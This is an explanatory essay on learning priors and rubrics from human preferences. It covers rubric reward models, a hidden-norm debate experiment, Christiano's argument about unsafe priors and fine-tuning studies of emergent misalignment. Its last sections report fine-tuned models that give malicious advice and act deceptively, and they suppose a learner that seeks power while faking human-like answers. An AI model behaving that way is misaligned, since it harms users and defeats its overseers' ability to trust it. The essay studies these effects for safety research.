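Wojtowicz and colleagues tested whether verbal reasons help predict individuals' moral choices. A language model gave reasons for each option in a set of everyday dilemmas and condensed those reasons into ten themes, including moral integrity, social harmony and privacy. The researchers represented each option as a 4,096-dimensional vector and found a direction in the vector space for each theme. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each participant's 20 choices, using only those ten directions.

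This model predicted held-out choices 8.1 percentage points more accurately than one that used ten random directions, which is a weak baseline. A standard statistical method that picks the directions along which the options vary most predicted somewhat less accurately than the themes on the dilemmas, and about as accurately in a parallel study of film choices. Much of the gain therefore came from having ten sensible directions, which didn't need to be nameable.

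Naming the directions lets people correct the model. When participants could reject its guesses about their reasons, accuracy on the dilemmas rose by another 4.5 points. The same kind of correction did not improve accuracy on films, but participants still preferred the corrected summaries of their tastes. So a person's approval of such a summary is weak evidence that it will predict their choices.

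### Learning rubrics from preferences

Work in 2025 and 2026 used this approach to build reward models with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for judging an answer. In *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a rubric for each pair of answers and check whether a judge using it picked the answer that people preferred. If not, the model revised the rubric, up to ten times. An algorithm then selected criteria that differed as much as possible from one another, and stopped when new ones were mostly repeats. After 70 pairs, it had about 60 criteria, which the researchers organised under five headings.

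Qwen3-8B, a small language model, averaged 84.6 per cent accuracy over four benchmarks when given the criteria. It averaged 84.5 with principles from Inverse Constitutional AI and 81.8 with no criteria. A neural reward model of the same size, trained on 26 million comparisons, scored 82.0, although the best neural reward model scored 90.9.

Xie and colleagues conclude that what people want from an answer is "highly compressible". But the criteria drawn from the 70 pairs raised the judge's accuracy by less than three points over what it achieved from training alone. The result shows that people's preferences take few extra words to describe to a language model, which could be true even if the preferences themselves are complex.

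The rubrics reduced one implicit bias. A language model trained on labels from the neural reward model Skywork won 55 per cent of comparisons on the Arena-Hard benchmark, but only 50 per cent after an adjustment for style, which suggests that Skywork had rewarded long or showy answers. A model that Xie and colleagues trained on rubric-guided labels rose from 54 to 57 per cent after the same adjustment.

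When language models write rubrics without seeing any preferences, they fall back on generic criteria such as clarity and completeness. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, measured the cost on a benchmark of hard comparisons, with the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, as the judge throughout:

| Source of the judge's criteria | Comparisons judged correctly |
|---|---|
| No written criteria | 55.2% |
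| The judge wrote its own | 59.0% |
| Learned from preferences | 82.8% |
| People wrote them for each question | 83.1% |

The benchmark uses pairs chosen for their misleading superficial features, so the gap would be smaller on ordinary questions. A stronger judge, GPT-5.4, hardly helped, reaching only 60.3 per cent with its own criteria. GPT-OSS-120B could apply good criteria when it had them, so the problem was the criteria it generated.

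To learn better criteria, Sun and colleagues asked the language model what distinguished the preferred answer from the rejected one, rather than what makes an answer good. They learned a weight for each criterion from about 36,600 comparisons, and searched for new criteria wherever the existing ones gave wrong or uncertain verdicts. The learned criteria fell well short of human ones only on safety questions, where they scored 84 per cent against 93. They attribute this gap to rare, high-stakes distinctions, such as when to refuse a request. Like the exception for someone who collapses on the lawn, these come up too rarely to learn from ordinary examples.

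Other researchers also use preferences to check the language model's suggestions. *OpenRubrics* (2025) and *CDRRM* (2026) discard rubrics that lead a judge to the wrong answer, and *CDRRM* also aims to remove criteria that reflect only the model's own assumptions. *C2* (2026) found that a reward model was less accurate with rubrics it wrote for itself than with none.

### Joining a debate with a hidden norm

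A language model is familiar with people's preferences between answers, but when it joins a group it may meet norms it has never read about. *Reading the Room* tests this with 48 invented norms, such as including a lightning-bolt emoji, beginning with the word "gramblix" or replacing "and" with "drendal". Two established agents, both GPT-5-nano, debate 50 exam questions and always follow one of these norms. The newcomer, Gemma-3 4B, answers more questions correctly when it can read their reasoning, but they reply only "No response" whenever its last message broke the norm. The newcomer mostly watches at first and takes part more as the debates go on.

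With only a record of its last ten debates, the newcomer got fewer than 30 per cent of the questions right. It rarely followed the norm, and a version that ran on Claude Sonnet did little better.

The researchers then added a second language model that edits the newcomer's messages. They tried four designs:

- The direct editor rewrites each message to resemble the established agents' messages, without stating a rule.
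- The infer-and-edit design states the norm in a sentence or two, then edits the message to comply.
- The contrastive design compares messages that follow the norm with messages that the group refused to answer.
- The theory-of-mind design also keeps track of what each established agent seems to believe the norm is.

All four designs helped, but none was reliable. The direct editor did best, following the norm about 61 per cent of the time on average. The infer-and-edit design reached 63 per cent with Gemma 4 31B as the editing model, but only 12 per cent with GPT-5 Nano and 6 per cent with Qwen3 8B. That design has to describe the norm first, and a wrong description spoils every edit that relies on it. The direct editor can reproduce a pattern without being able to describe it.

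The formal length of a rule was a poor guide to whether these models would follow it, since some short rules were much harder than others. Across the designs, agents followed rules about using a word an exact number of times in 17 per cent of cases, compared with 42 per cent for rules about using it at least a given number of times. With Qwen3 8B, the direct editor began messages with "gramblix" 62 per cent of the time when the norm required it, but with "zorbax" only 2 per cent, although the two rules have the same length in any ordinary grammar. This difference may come from how the model splits made-up words into tokens, or from the particular examples it saw.

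In another experiment, individual agents had habits that the group didn't enforce. Designs that followed the norm better also copied more of these habits. In one case the norm was to include a lightning bolt, and the theory-of-mind design concluded that every message needed a lightning bolt, a star, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish". A learner that assumed norms are shared would have checked whether both established agents did each of these things. The model's instructions were to look for what was present in every established agent's messages and to prefer the simplest rule, so asking a language model for a simple rule evidently doesn't give it a working simplicity prior.

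The researchers then limited messages to 200 words and gave the established agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet, so that copying these habits left less room for anything else. Both accuracy and norm-following fell steeply for nearly every design. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest editing model, each fell by more than half. The researchers infer that the models had kept copying the habits. A selective learner would have dropped the sonnet and kept the norm, as children tend to.

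The researchers tested the four designs only on small and medium-sized models (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3 8B and GPT-5 Nano), and they tested Claude Sonnet with memory alone. Stronger models may copy more selectively, although the NormGym results suggest that hidden norms are still difficult for them.

### Christiano's argument for better priors

Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, argued in a 2020 essay that a bad prior can make an AI system unsafe as well as inefficient. He compares neural networks to a universal prior, which gives some probability to every pattern that a computer could produce, because they can represent a vast range of patterns. The choice of universal prior matters when data are limited, and Christiano thinks that random programs make a poor one. An intelligent agent could improve on it just by thinking, for example by dismissing any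 hypothesis that doesn't explain why the agent exists.

Some of the programs in a universal prior describe agents of this kind, and a learner may adopt one. Suppose a direct description of the world takes 100,000 bits. Describing an agent takes 20,000 bits, and describing the same world under that agent's better prior takes another 50,000. The total is 70,000 bits, so a simplicity prior favours the indirect description. The learner would then contain a reasoner with its own goal, which may not generalise to unfamiliar situations as people would want. Christiano also worries that training favours systems whose goals depend on things people can easily check, when much of what people care about is hard to check.

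His solution is to give the learner a better prior from the start, so that no agent inside it has an advantage. In a companion proposal, the learner looks for a text Z, containing background facts and rules of reasoning, that maximises

log P(Z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, Z)

Here xᵢ is a case and yᵢ is its outcome. People judge how plausible the text is and predict each outcome assuming the text is true. Neither task requires anyone to read all the data, so neural networks can learn to imitate both judgments and then use the best text to predict new cases. Inverse Constitutional AI has nearly the same form, but it replaces the people with a language model and P(Z) with a limit on the number of principles.

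A reply to the essay accepts that such a system would have an incentive to generalise as people do, but doubts that this is enough. The system might still seek power and give the answers people would give only because that served its purpose. Methods that prevent this might also deal with unsafe priors, which would make the proposal unnecessary. The proposal also looks much harder to carry out than ordinary training. Christiano himself is unsure how serious the problem is in practice.

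If a language model is used instead of people to judge which principles are plausible, the bias towards generic criteria seen in the results on rubrics becomes part of the prior. People would then have to check the principles as well as the predictions.

### Broad and narrow changes in fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples, shows what a network's implicit prior favours when the data leave the choice open. In a 2025 study described in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then also gave malicious advice and acted deceptively on unrelated topics, which researchers call emergent misalignment. This didn't happen in models trained on secure code or on insecure code that users had requested for teaching.

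Suppose every training example gives harmful advice in reply to a medical question. "Give harmful advice" and "give harmful advice about medicine" both fit. Fine-tuning usually scores only the answers, taking the questions as given, and in that case the size principle doesn't favour the narrower rule. As with the week of rain in the park, the examples then fit both rules equally well, so which one the network learns depends on its prior.

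A language model's prior tends to favour the broad rule over the narrow one. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, found that models can learn the narrow behaviour, but that the general one is more stable and efficient. In an earlier post, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, members of the team trained models to give bad advice only about medicine by penalising changes in their behaviour on other subjects. A reader's comment on the post suggests that the penalty was necessary because the narrow behaviour needs an extra condition, "if the question is medical", and the model does badly on the training data whenever it misjudges that condition. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tried 29 training schedules on one model and subject, and found none that made the model behave better on other subjects while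 fitting the training data equally well.

All this resembles a simplicity prior, since the broad rule has one clause fewer. But Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that answers were more malicious the closer the test question was to the training data in the original model's internal representation. The correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data. They also found no general direction of misalignment that carried over from one model to another. If the network had adopted the rule "give harmful advice", distance should have mattered much less. It may instead be doing something closer to generalising by similarity, which doesn't require a rule.

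The size of the effect also depends on how researchers measure it. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* reports that longer test questions substantially change results on the standard benchmark. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers still disagree about the cause. Some think fine-tuning strengthens a malicious character the model had already learned, some think the model responds to the intent the data imply, and others think the training process itself is responsible.

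The experiment in which the insecure code was meant for teaching favours an explanation involving intent, because the code was insecure in both cases and only its apparent purpose differed. Similarly, a patient who caught her doctor deliberately giving bad advice about one drug would stop trusting him about the others. The inference from narrow harm to a bad character may therefore be quite human, but it has an unwanted result, because the model takes on that character where a person would become wary of it.

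This evidence supports part of Christiano's argument. When several generalisations fit the data, a network's prior can lead it to one that its developers would reject. Experts surveyed before the results came out failed to predict that this would happen. But these models had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so their bias differs from that of an untrained network. The experiments also don't show that training produced an internal agent with a better prior and goals of its own, which is the part of the argument that worries Christiano most.
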